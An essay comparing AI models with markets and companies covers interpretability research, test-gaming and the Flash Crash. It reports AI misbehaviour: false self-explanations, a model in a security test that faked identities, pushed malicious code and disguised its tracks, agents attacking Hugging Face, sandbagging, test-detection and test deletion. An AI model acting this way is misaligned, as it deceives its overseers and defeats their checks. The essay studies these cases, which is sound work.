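To undo this mixing, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It tries to rewrite the neurons' values as a sum of a few patterns from a long catalogue:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of neuron values. Each d is a pattern, called a *feature*, such as the one for lemons, and each z is the strength of that feature in the text. Training reduces the difference between x and the sum while penalizing the use of features, so most of the z's end up at zero. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, often with another AI model's help.

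Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also test what a feature does by strengthening or weakening it. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is better evidence than reading texts because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

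A list of features doesn't show how they work together. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) investigate this by drawing an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps that lead from a particular input to the next token of the answer.

1. They train a large set of features to imitate part of the calculation in each layer, and put them in its place. The result is a *replacement model*, which is easier to read. On a small test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases.
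2. For the input they want to study, they add corrections that make the replacement's numbers agree exactly with the original's. Nobody can interpret the corrections, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature and to the answer. Even a short input can produce millions of these connections.
4. A program removes the features that matter least. It typically discards nine-tenths of them and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. Hundreds usually remain, so the researchers group similar ones together and label the groups.
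5. They return to the original model, suppress or exchange some features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

A finished graph therefore simplifies a model that itself simplifies human writing. The graphs are also known to leave out part of how *attention* works, the mechanism models use to move information from one word to another. They show that the information moved but not why.

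### What the method found

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic was then selling. They asked it to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a memorised shortcut to the answer, Austin, but also a two-step route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

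The researchers also asked the model for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, although it produces one token at a time and could have waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found this kind of planning in about half of the poems they examined.

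An addition problem is the most relevant example for questioning a model. Asked for 36 + 59, the model used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

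That is the method schoolbooks teach, but the graph did not show the model using it. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, but learned to add through a separate process. An investigator who only asked the model would have got a clear and sensible answer that was false.

The participants in the Swedish experiment also gave sensible reasons that could not be true, so the addition example doesn't by itself show that models explain themselves less reliably than people do. But the psychologists needed a card trick to catch the mismatch, and even then they could not see why anyone had preferred a face. The model was easier to look into in this one respect, because the AI researchers could compare its explanation with a good part of the calculation.

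Many models now write out their working before they answer, which gives people more evidence of how they reached the answer. SusanC, a reader of Schliesser's essay, was testing a model as a filter for sexual content, and it let through stories in which two characters were obviously attracted to each other. The working showed that the model had detected the attraction but that her instructions mentioned only explicit sex, so she knew what to rewrite. But the working can also mislead. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, a model started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

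These examples are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They warn against relying on the method for safety checks. It might catch a model pursuing a hidden goal, but finding nothing would be only slight evidence that the model had no such goal.

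### Progress and doubts since 2025

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the models' growing ability. He was willing to bet that researchers would have something like a reliable brain scan for AI within five to ten years, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems in its models by 2027.

Other people can now check some of the work. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for models whose parameters are public. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have reproduced and extended the original results. Labelling features by hand is slow, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a way for language models to do it. This may be the only practical way to label millions of features, but it brings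 back Rousseau's problem, because people then have to trust one model's description of another.

There is also new reason to doubt whether the features are what they seem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four popular designs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, a figure that would normally look fairly good.

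They then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, which had some of their settings kept at or near random values. The restricted versions did almost as well. They scored 0.87 on how easy their features were to interpret, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of making targeted changes to a model. The features researchers have found may still be real, but high scores on these tests are weak evidence that they are.

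The artificial data may not resemble what goes on in a real model. If it does, the autoencoders' results are a problem for anyone checking a model for a dangerous habit that rarely appears, because they mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones, which such a check would need most. The case studies from 2025 are somewhat better supported, because they used a related technique instead of ordinary autoencoders, and the researchers tested each explanation by changing the original model.

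Explanations can also conflict. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites studies in which different circuits, or groups of connected parts, reproduce a model's behaviour equally well. The price of tin can have rival explanations too. It could have reached 26 euros because of a flood or because of a battery maker, but someone who visited the mine could find the missing fact that settles the question. The researchers already have every number in the model and still can't tell which circuit is the right explanation. The problem is a little less severe at a coarser level, where other work finds that the broad structure of circuits changes little as models grow.

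Another obstacle is the computing power required. Circuits could help people check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal calculation. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) aims to do this, but notes that tracing everything takes a great deal of computing power when the reasoning is long, as it usually is for hard problems.

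In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow, and say it is unclear whether present methods are good enough to deal with the most serious failures.

Battistoli's claim that no auditor could trace a model's output is now too strong, because researchers have partly done it for some short inputs. But a company cannot yet pick an arbitrary decision made by a large model and expect an auditor to explain it fully.

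### What people can do to a model but not to an economy

A model may be easier to examine than any society because engineers can run controlled experiments on it. In an afternoon, they can copy a model, give it the same input again, record every number it computes, and change one part while keeping the others fixed. By contrast, economists still disagree about how much the crisis that began after the American government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail in September 2008 would have been reduced by a rescue, and nobody can go back, save Lehman and leave everything else as it was. Amodei similarly encourages neuroscientists to study artificial networks, because data are much easier to collect from them than from brains.

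The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. They reported in 2004 that applicants with names common among white Americans got about 50 per cent more replies than applicants with names common among black Americans. The result was strong evidence that employers as a group discriminated. It could not show whether a particular employer had, because each received only a few CVs, and sending an employer the same CV under two names would have aroused suspicion.

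An examiner with access to a bank's model could submit one applicant's file a thousand times, changing only the name, and find out whether the name affected this applicant's result. A clerk given the same test would recognise the file the second time. People also change their behaviour when they know someone is studying them, and some models have behaved differently under test too. But a copy of a model doesn't remember the previous trial unless somebody gives it a record.

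Changing one part at a time is less powerful than it sounds, because there are so many parts. The software package *circuit-tracer* lets users set a feature to any value and watch how the output changes. Suppose each such test took one second. Testing each of 30 million features once, on a single input, would take

30,000,000 seconds ≈ 347 days

Some features matter only in combination, as the missed payment and the recent move did for the woman who applied for a loan. There are about 450 trillion pairs of features. For one input, testing them all would take some 14 million years, though a million copies working side by side could do it in 14. Researchers therefore need good guesses about where to look, and attribution graphs are meant to provide them.

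A complete record of what an AI system did is possible but may not exist. Schliesser points out that language models have no equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so after an accident investigators may not be sure which instructions or internal states led to the output. In principle, the company needs to save only the version of the model, everything it received and any random choices it made. Engineers could then regenerate the rest by running the model again, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. But someone has to decide to save these things before the accident happens.

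Investigators also can't rerun events outside the model. If a model sent an email and the recipient sold his house, investigators can reproduce the email but not the sale.

The company that owns a model can copy it and examine its internals, but customers and people subject to its decisions mostly cannot. Markets and governments are sometimes more open to outsiders. A journalist investigating a ministry can call the people who work there, and some of them will talk. Outsiders can examine models with public parameters, but what they learn may not apply to a private model used to refuse someone a loan.

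The table compares what an investigator with full permission could do with each kind of system.

| | Market | Bureaucracy | Ordinary software | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it for reasons | Participants can explain their own decisions, but not the result | Officials can explain most decisions, and files help to check them | Programmers can often explain what they wrote | A language model will answer, but perhaps not accurately |
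| See every step | Trades and prices, but not what people were thinking | What officials wrote down | Yes, if someone kept the code and the data | Yes, as numbers |
| Copy it and run a case again | No | No, though similar cases can go to different offices | Yes | Yes, but not the people and systems around it |
| Change one part and hold the rest fixed | Hardly ever, because everyone else responds | Sometimes, in a trial | Yes | Yes, but with far too many combinations to try |
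| Explain a particular outcome | Seldom | Usually | Usually, with enough time | Sometimes, and only in part |

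## Whether speed, goals and superior ability set AI apart

Even if an auditor could explain every decision an AI model made, AI might still differ in kind from markets and bureaucracies. It would if it had ideas that no group of people could have, acted before anyone could respond, or pursued aims of its own. Any of these differences would matter most for the coping test, because the ways people live with older systems might stop working.

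Companies make a good test case, since they are also artificial and can do things no individual can. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, considers the risk of a robot takeover very small, but points out that people already share the world with artificial agents that own property, sign contracts and plan how to reach their goals. In 1985 Apple forced out Steve Jobs, one of its founders, and Kuipers takes this as evidence that a large company is a separate agent from even its most powerful member. If companies already have the features that worry people about AI, AI may be only a more extreme case.

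### Ideas that people can have and recognise

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared companies with AI in 2018. He agrees that a company is more or less an agent and can beat any individual at some tasks. SpaceX designs better rockets than any engineer could alone, because specialists in engines, aerodynamics and electronics each do what they are best at. Miles thinks specialisation lets a company do a wide range of work well, but no part of it much better than a human specialist could, since a human specialist still has to do each part.

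Some tasks, such as finding a good strategy, are hard to divide. A company can instead ask many people for suggestions and pick the best, and Miles built a toy model of this. The quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas fall between 80 and 120. If *n* people think independently and the company always picks the best idea, its expected quality is

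100 + 20mₙ

where mₙ is the expected highest of *n* draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so the best idea averages about 111, 150 and 165. (The figures Miles gives in the video are lower than his assumptions imply.)

The best idea from all eight billion people on Earth would be rated only about 228. A thousand people would reach a good idea sooner than one person, but it wouldn't be a new kind of idea, because one person would think of something rated 165 or better about once in 1,700 attempts.

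Miles admits that the model overestimates companies, because colleagues often share the same training and blind spots, and managers don't always recognise the best idea. The table shows how much this could matter. In the third column, half of the variance in the quality of ideas comes from a factor everyone in the company shares. The last column also adds a random error, with a standard deviation of 20, to the managers' judgement of each idea.

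| People | Independent ideas, perfect choice | Half the variance shared, perfect choice | Half the variance shared, imperfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |

With both corrections, a thousand people do worse than ten did under the original assumptions.

The model may underestimate companies in other ways. Its scale is arbitrary, so an idea rated 165 could be worth slightly more than one rated 150 or a thousand times more. Very good ideas may be less rare than a bell curve implies, which would favour large groups. The model also leaves out how colleagues improve each other's ideas.

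AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects some old experiments on group performance. In 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. On the problems that nobody solved, most of the rejected suggestions were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. Small groups doing puzzles are weak evidence about large companies, but the results suggest that groups gain a good deal from catching errors, which Miles's model leaves out.

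Miles puts most weight on recognising good ideas. His example is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which a commentator took for a mistake. AlphaGo calculated that the chance of a human playing it was about one in 10,000. In a company of 10,000 Go players, somebody might well suggest the move, but Miles thinks the people in charge would turn it down because it looked bad.

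Miles's limit is too strict as a general rule, because a company can adopt an idea that nobody understands if it can test the idea cheaply. Drug companies screen thousands of compounds, and online shops show different customers two versions of a page and keep whichever sells more. Like the students who improved the wheel, they only need to measure the result. The limit does apply when a trial is expensive or irreversible. Anyone can see that a rocket design was bad after the rocket explodes, but judging the blueprint before launch takes much the same skill as drawing it.

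One of his other examples, the computer game StarCraft, is out of date. He chose it because people still played it better than programs did, and argued that a company could do little better than hire the best player. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players. His point about committees holds up better. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, although he said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

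### Three ways to surpass people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intelligence far beyond the human level could take. A *speed superintelligence* could do what a person does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* would consist of many smaller minds that together far outperformed anything existing today. A *quality superintelligence* would be at least as fast as a person and could do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that other animals can't.

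AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, compares companies with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective form, since they can design every part of a phone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, though Bostrom had something far more powerful in mind. They don't have the speed or quality forms. No number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity.

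Nobody has tried the experiment with the physicists. Readers of *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's chapter, disagreed about how much a larger group can achieve. One of them, PhilGoetz, estimated that important advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't keep up with what others publish. Another, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought that people had made the easy discoveries first. This reader had published one simple experiment and could never do another that simple in the same field. A better-organised group could achieve far more than today's scientists if PhilGoetz is right, but if the graphene researcher is right, problems will get harder for an AI as well.

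Speed and quality of thought are also hard to separate. People could carry out any program by hand given enough time, so a better mind might only be one that finishes the same steps sooner. But the difference is enormous in practice, and working through a model's calculations by hand would not help people understand its answer.

A comment on the AI Impacts article proposes a stricter standard. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to you if you can't find a better way to reach its goals than the one it chooses. A modern chess program meets this standard relative to almost every human player, so a player who sees it make a strange move should assume the move is good. Companies don't meet it. Their share prices often rise when they dismiss a chief executive whom investors had long considered a mistake. Another reader replied that efficiency depends on who is judging, so an institution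 could be efficient relative to some people or organisations and not others.

By this standard, the general-purpose models of 2026 are more like companies than like chess programs. The best can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, and they have produced new mathematical proofs, but reviewers still find plain mistakes in their work. The premise that AI has better ideas than any group of people is true of some games and perhaps of a growing number of narrow tasks. It is not true of ability in general, though it may become true of a future system.

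### Reacting quickly and getting a lot done

Speed matters in a different way, which Miles explains with two terms from computing. *Throughput* is how much work a system does in a given time. *Latency* is how long one step or response takes. Suppose you post a friend a disk holding 20 terabytes of data and it arrives two days later. Your friend received more than 900 million bits a second on average, but waited two days for the first one. An old dial-up connection would deliver the first bits almost at once and the last ones about 90 years later.

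Companies are like the disk in the post. They can raise their throughput by hiring, but a response that needs a person's decision has to wait for that person, and often for several others. Hiring also does little for work that people have to do in sequence. If a share *s* of a job must happen in order and *n* people can divide the rest equally, they can finish at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one person. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl devised for machines. When *s* is one-tenth, ten people are about five times as fast as one, and no number of people can be more than ten times as fast.

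An organisation can prepare quick responses in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who steals chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee may try to stop the thief immediately, following procedures the company wrote months or years earlier, but during the theft the company is no quicker than the employee.

Miles thinks companies are controllable in big part because they react slowly enough for even governments to sometimes keep up. In the United States, companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the authorities and wait 30 days. A board that meets monthly might make one major decision in that time. A program that acted every ten seconds would take 259,200 actions, and officials who read its reports at the end of the month could do nothing about most of those actions.

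Companies' slowness can't be the only reason governments can control them, though, because companies are often quicker than their regulators. Accounting rule-makers took forty years to replace the lease standard that companies had learned to get around. Companies also depend on employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and on premises and bank accounts, which a court can seize.

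Telephone switches and trading programs have acted faster than people for decades, but each could do only one kind of task. Miles was worried about a system that combined their speed with general ability. Current models partly fit that description. They can write a page in seconds on almost any subject, and engineers can run thousands of copies at once. Their speed advantage is smaller on long jobs, where an agent may need several attempts or have to wait for other software or a person's approval. The premise about speed describes current systems much better than the premise about ability does.

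Speed may also be the easiest difference to address. Engineers can require approvals or build in delays, as stock exchanges do with circuit breakers. But people use AI partly because it is fast, so a developer that makes its agents wait may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Who wants what a company wants

According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), the philosopher Christian List requires an agent to have states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would like the world to be, and the ability to act on both. A simple robot can meet these conditions, and *Beyond Personhood* (2024) notes that List and his co-author Philip Pettit use one as their standard example. List also counts firms, courts and states as agents, since social scientists can't make sense of what these organisations do without treating them as having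 goals.

List and Pettit use voting examples to show that a group's views can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to open a shop only if demand is high and the rent is affordable.

| | Demand is high | Rent is affordable | Open the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

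Each director's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the shop. If the board votes on the two conditions and does whatever follows, it will open a shop that most directors oppose. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent results from members with consistent views if it counts members equally and settles each question in the same way, using only members' views on that question.

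The philosopher Manuel Velasquez, whose objection Fourie summarises, replies that a company's actions always begin with its members. In his view, only people literally have beliefs and purposes, and we merely talk as if companies did. Whichever side is right, people are behind every decision a company makes. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), which opposes giving AI systems legal personality, argues that the comparison between companies and AI fails partly for this reason.

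A company's official goal is also looser than the legal duty to maximise profit that people often describe. Kuipers found that directors can consider employees, customers and the environment too, as long as they can justify this by the company's long-term interests. But he thinks competition gives companies something like a drive to survive, because those that don't protect their wealth disappear. He wrote that robots may or may not have such a drive, since people design them. This is less reassuring for trained models, because engineers choose the training objective but not what the model learns from it.

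List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks there are good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. His argument is much the same as the argument for regarding companies as agents. People can often explain what a system does better by its goals than by its algorithm, and he takes this as evidence that the goals are real. He also considers the objection that a language model may answer differently when the user or the wording changes, in which case it may have no stable internal state that works as a belief.

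On List's account, an intention causes an action if the agent would not have acted without the intention, and with it would have acted in other similar circumstances too. This suggests a way to check for stable goals. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test that its program keeps failing. If it does this however the user words the request, a goal such as "make all the tests pass" is a good explanation. If it repairs the program instead after a small change in wording, the goal is at best short-lived. List allows for such cases, since he thinks agency can be richer or narrower.

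The philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros, whom Fourie cites, set a higher standard for agency. They require an agent to maintain itself and to have norms that come from what it needs to keep existing, as living things do. They conclude that current language models are not agents. A company might not pass their test either.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that models can at least pursue a goal by taking steps nobody asked for. Fourie describes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of *instrumental goals*, which an agent adopts because they help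 it reach a goal it already has.

However, the test gave the model its original goal, and the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were likewise working on an evaluation. These cases are good evidence that a model can deceptively pursue an assigned goal for as long as a task lasts. They are much weaker evidence that any model has a goal of its own that persists across tasks, and an argument about AI slowly accumulating power would depend on models having such goals.

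### Good behaviour under examination

An agent that pursues a goal may also respond to the people studying it. Scientific American's *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?* points out that people, unlike atoms, can react to what scientists say about them. Economists have encountered two forms of this reflexivity.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. In the early 1980s the British government tried to reduce inflation by limiting the growth of a broad measure of the money supply. The measure grew much faster than planned, but inflation fell anyway.

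The American economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism in 1976. Economists were using past data to predict the effects of new policies, although people change their behaviour when they expect a policy to change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

with everything in per cent. While people expect inflation of 2 per cent, the records show that inflation of 6 per cent goes with unemployment of 3 per cent. A government that looks only at the records may decide to keep inflation at 6 per cent for good. Once people expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5, and the country is left with the inflation.

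Companies can respond to measurement more deliberately. From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars' pollution controls worked fully only during the test, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers noticed the discrepancy when they drove the cars with measuring equipment on board.

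Some AI models also act differently when they detect a test. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that some models wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked artificial, and that some behaved better when they did. Fourie mentions *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities.

Even imperfect detection can make test results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real cases but in only 0.01 per cent of the cases it takes for tests, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. An examiner will then see a rate of

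0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

so the model will look about nine times as safe as it is.

Volkswagen engineers wrote the software that cheated on emissions tests, and investigators could read their emails and question them. An AI model could come to behave similarly without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only in those situations.

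In other respects, it is easier to detect when a model changes its behavior because of a test than when a society does. Engineers can run the same model with and without the clues that reveal a test, and interpretability may help them find the internal signal that the model has recognized one. A finished model also has no information about new tests unless somebody gives it access to current information. Later models may have it, though, because developers train them on text that can include descriptions of earlier tests.

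### Why companies have not destroyed the world

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, uses companies to challenge the argument that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, she restates that argument with companies in place of AI. Shortened, it goes like this:

1. Companies tend to pursue goals.
2. It is hard to give them exactly the right goals, and even slightly wrong ones would lead to disaster.
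3. Companies are more capable than individual people, so they will gain power until people lose control of the future.

Companies do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end human life, so the argument seems to prove too much. Grace notes that companies consist of people, who can restrain them to some degree, and that they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. She replies that if this is why companies are safe, the argument about AI has to mention these conditions and show that they won't hold for AI.

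Grace also doubts that most goals would make seizing power worthwhile. She imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share while more or less obeying the law. In her scenario, people buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to increase sales. She accepts that the danger from AI is a reasonable concern, and objects mainly to treating disaster as overwhelmingly likely.

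Miles raises recognition and latency to try to supply the conditions she asks for. A company can't do much that its managers would never approve, and it can't move faster than they do. A future AI might have neither limit. His answer is reasonable, but it depends on how much AI turns out to differ from companies in these ways, which nobody can learn by studying companies.

Companies have also done more harm when they faced fewer restraints. During the Bengal famine of 1770, the East India Company kept collecting taxes while a large part of the population starved. The British parliament first passed a law to regulate the company's rule in 1773. In the early nineteenth century, the company ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament did not take over the government of India until 1858.

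States are the most powerful organisations today, and companies are fairly safe partly because states don't let them keep armies or nuclear weapons. But states have built thousands of nuclear weapons and have come close to using them by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Any argument from the record of large organisations should count such cases too. The record is still partly reassuring, because states check each other and no government has ever ruled the whole world.

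Grace's comparison works best against alarming claims about the AI of 2026. Those systems are fast, can deceive people during a task, and sometimes recognise tests, but people can still find their mistakes and switch them off. The arguments that AI will overpower everyone also assume that it will be generally superior to people and have lasting goals, which remain predictions. People who make these predictions can fairly reply that models' abilities have been growing much faster than companies' abilities.

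AI may also come to depend less on people. A company could do nothing if all its employees resigned. An AI system that could earn money, maintain its computers and design its successors could keep operating without human workers. In 2026 every large model still depended on thousands of people to make its chips, supply its electricity and repair its machines.

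## What changes when AI works inside markets, offices and software

People in markets, software companies and government offices are also starting to depend on AI models. Their usual ways of coping with systems they don't fully understand date from a time when people did all the work. Those methods assume, for example, that an investigator can ask an official for her reasons, or that somebody has read a program before a company uses it.

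### The Flash Crash

Traders handed over much of their work to programs early. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered in about half an hour. The staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, gave the official account in CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A blog post, *Flash Crash report released* (2010), reprints the summary, which describes these steps (all times are for New York):

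1. Worries about Greek debt had been pushing prices down all day, and buyers were getting scarce. In the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, standing offers to buy had shrunk from nearly 6 billion dollars in the morning to 2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a further fall in its shares. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. An earlier sale of this size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.
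3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold much for long, probably bought the first contracts. At 2:41 they began to sell them on. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. By 2:45 the price had dropped another 3 per cent. The high-frequency programs were now mostly trading with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to 58 million dollars, and the price lost a further 1.7 per cent.
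5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic rule stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.
6. Many individual shares kept falling. Firms had set their programs to pause after sudden price changes so that staff could check what was happening, and some staff feared a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. With so many buyers gone, some orders met placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. Some shares sold for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

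Invented figures make the third step easier to see. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the fund's program sells about 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells 2,700, although no new investor wants them. The program used volume to estimate how many people were willing to buy, which usually works but failed badly that afternoon.

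Pausing was also reasonable for each firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers that other firms were counting on. Similarly, each telephone switch reset as a safeguard in 1990, which spread the failure.

These were simple trading programs, not modern AI, and the fund's rule fits in one sentence. The crash was hard to understand because of how the programs interacted.

Explaining the crash took much longer than the crash itself. The regulators' staffs released preliminary findings on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Other researchers have since argued about nearly every part of the explanation.

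The exchange where the fund sold its contracts objected that such sales were too small or too common to explain such an unusual event, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying the last contracts at a good price before slower traders could, and selling when buyers were scarce.

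In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, with conduct that had contributed to the crash. His program placed very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and kept moving them so that almost nobody could accept them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders that day, and Sarao admitted that he had contributed to the imbalance. But he cancelled the orders at 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

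Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it very unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every order in the E-Mini market and found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. Sarao's admission doesn't resolve whether he caused the crash, since a court settlement can establish that he broke the law without showing what would have happened if he hadn't. *The Flash Crash* supports the official account, but is less certain that the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a major share fund had been arriving later and later, and prices recovered right after the data feed began to mark those reports as delayed.

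Aldrich and colleagues also explain that the question is so hard because nobody can rerun that afternoon and researchers could not see the rules the trading programs followed. Kirilenko and colleagues add that after they published their first results, the CFTC shut off academic access to the relevant data.

If trading firms replaced those programs with trained models, investigators would lose some of the help they had in 2010, because a firm might no longer be able to state the rule its program followed. But a firm that had saved its model could help them in another way, by running it again on prices from the day of the crash and changing one input at a time. To reproduce the crash, investigators would need models from many firms, and competing firms have good reasons not to share them.

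### Code that nobody may have read closely

Programmers usually change a shared program by submitting a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues check before anyone merges it into the main code. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

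The developers nearly reached the target in the tenth month. A typical developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

Each reviewer was by then handling about twice as many pull requests. Suppose a reviewer used to spend half an hour on each of 20 requests a month. With 40, she has to find another ten hours or spend only 15 minutes on each. The additional requests at this company were also larger. Within months, automated reviewers covered more of the changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

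Engineers did not have to undo or repair a larger share of the changes than before. This is good news about tested performance, at least for faults that show up quickly. But code review is also meant to spread knowledge of the program among the people who work on it. An automated reviewer may catch a mistake as well as a colleague would, but afterwards at most one person knows how the new code works.

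He and his colleagues measured output, review and repairs, none of which shows whether anyone understands the code. Lost understanding tends to matter later, when someone has to change the code. Between 2024 and 2026, this company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million. Output rose mostly in newer projects and barely in old ones, so AI seems to have helped least where code had accumulated the most.

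The researchers also can't tell exactly how much of the increase AI caused. They compared each developer's output with that person's earlier output and allowed for changes among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same, but developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also paid for unlimited use, and the researchers regard its results as closer to an upper limit than an average.

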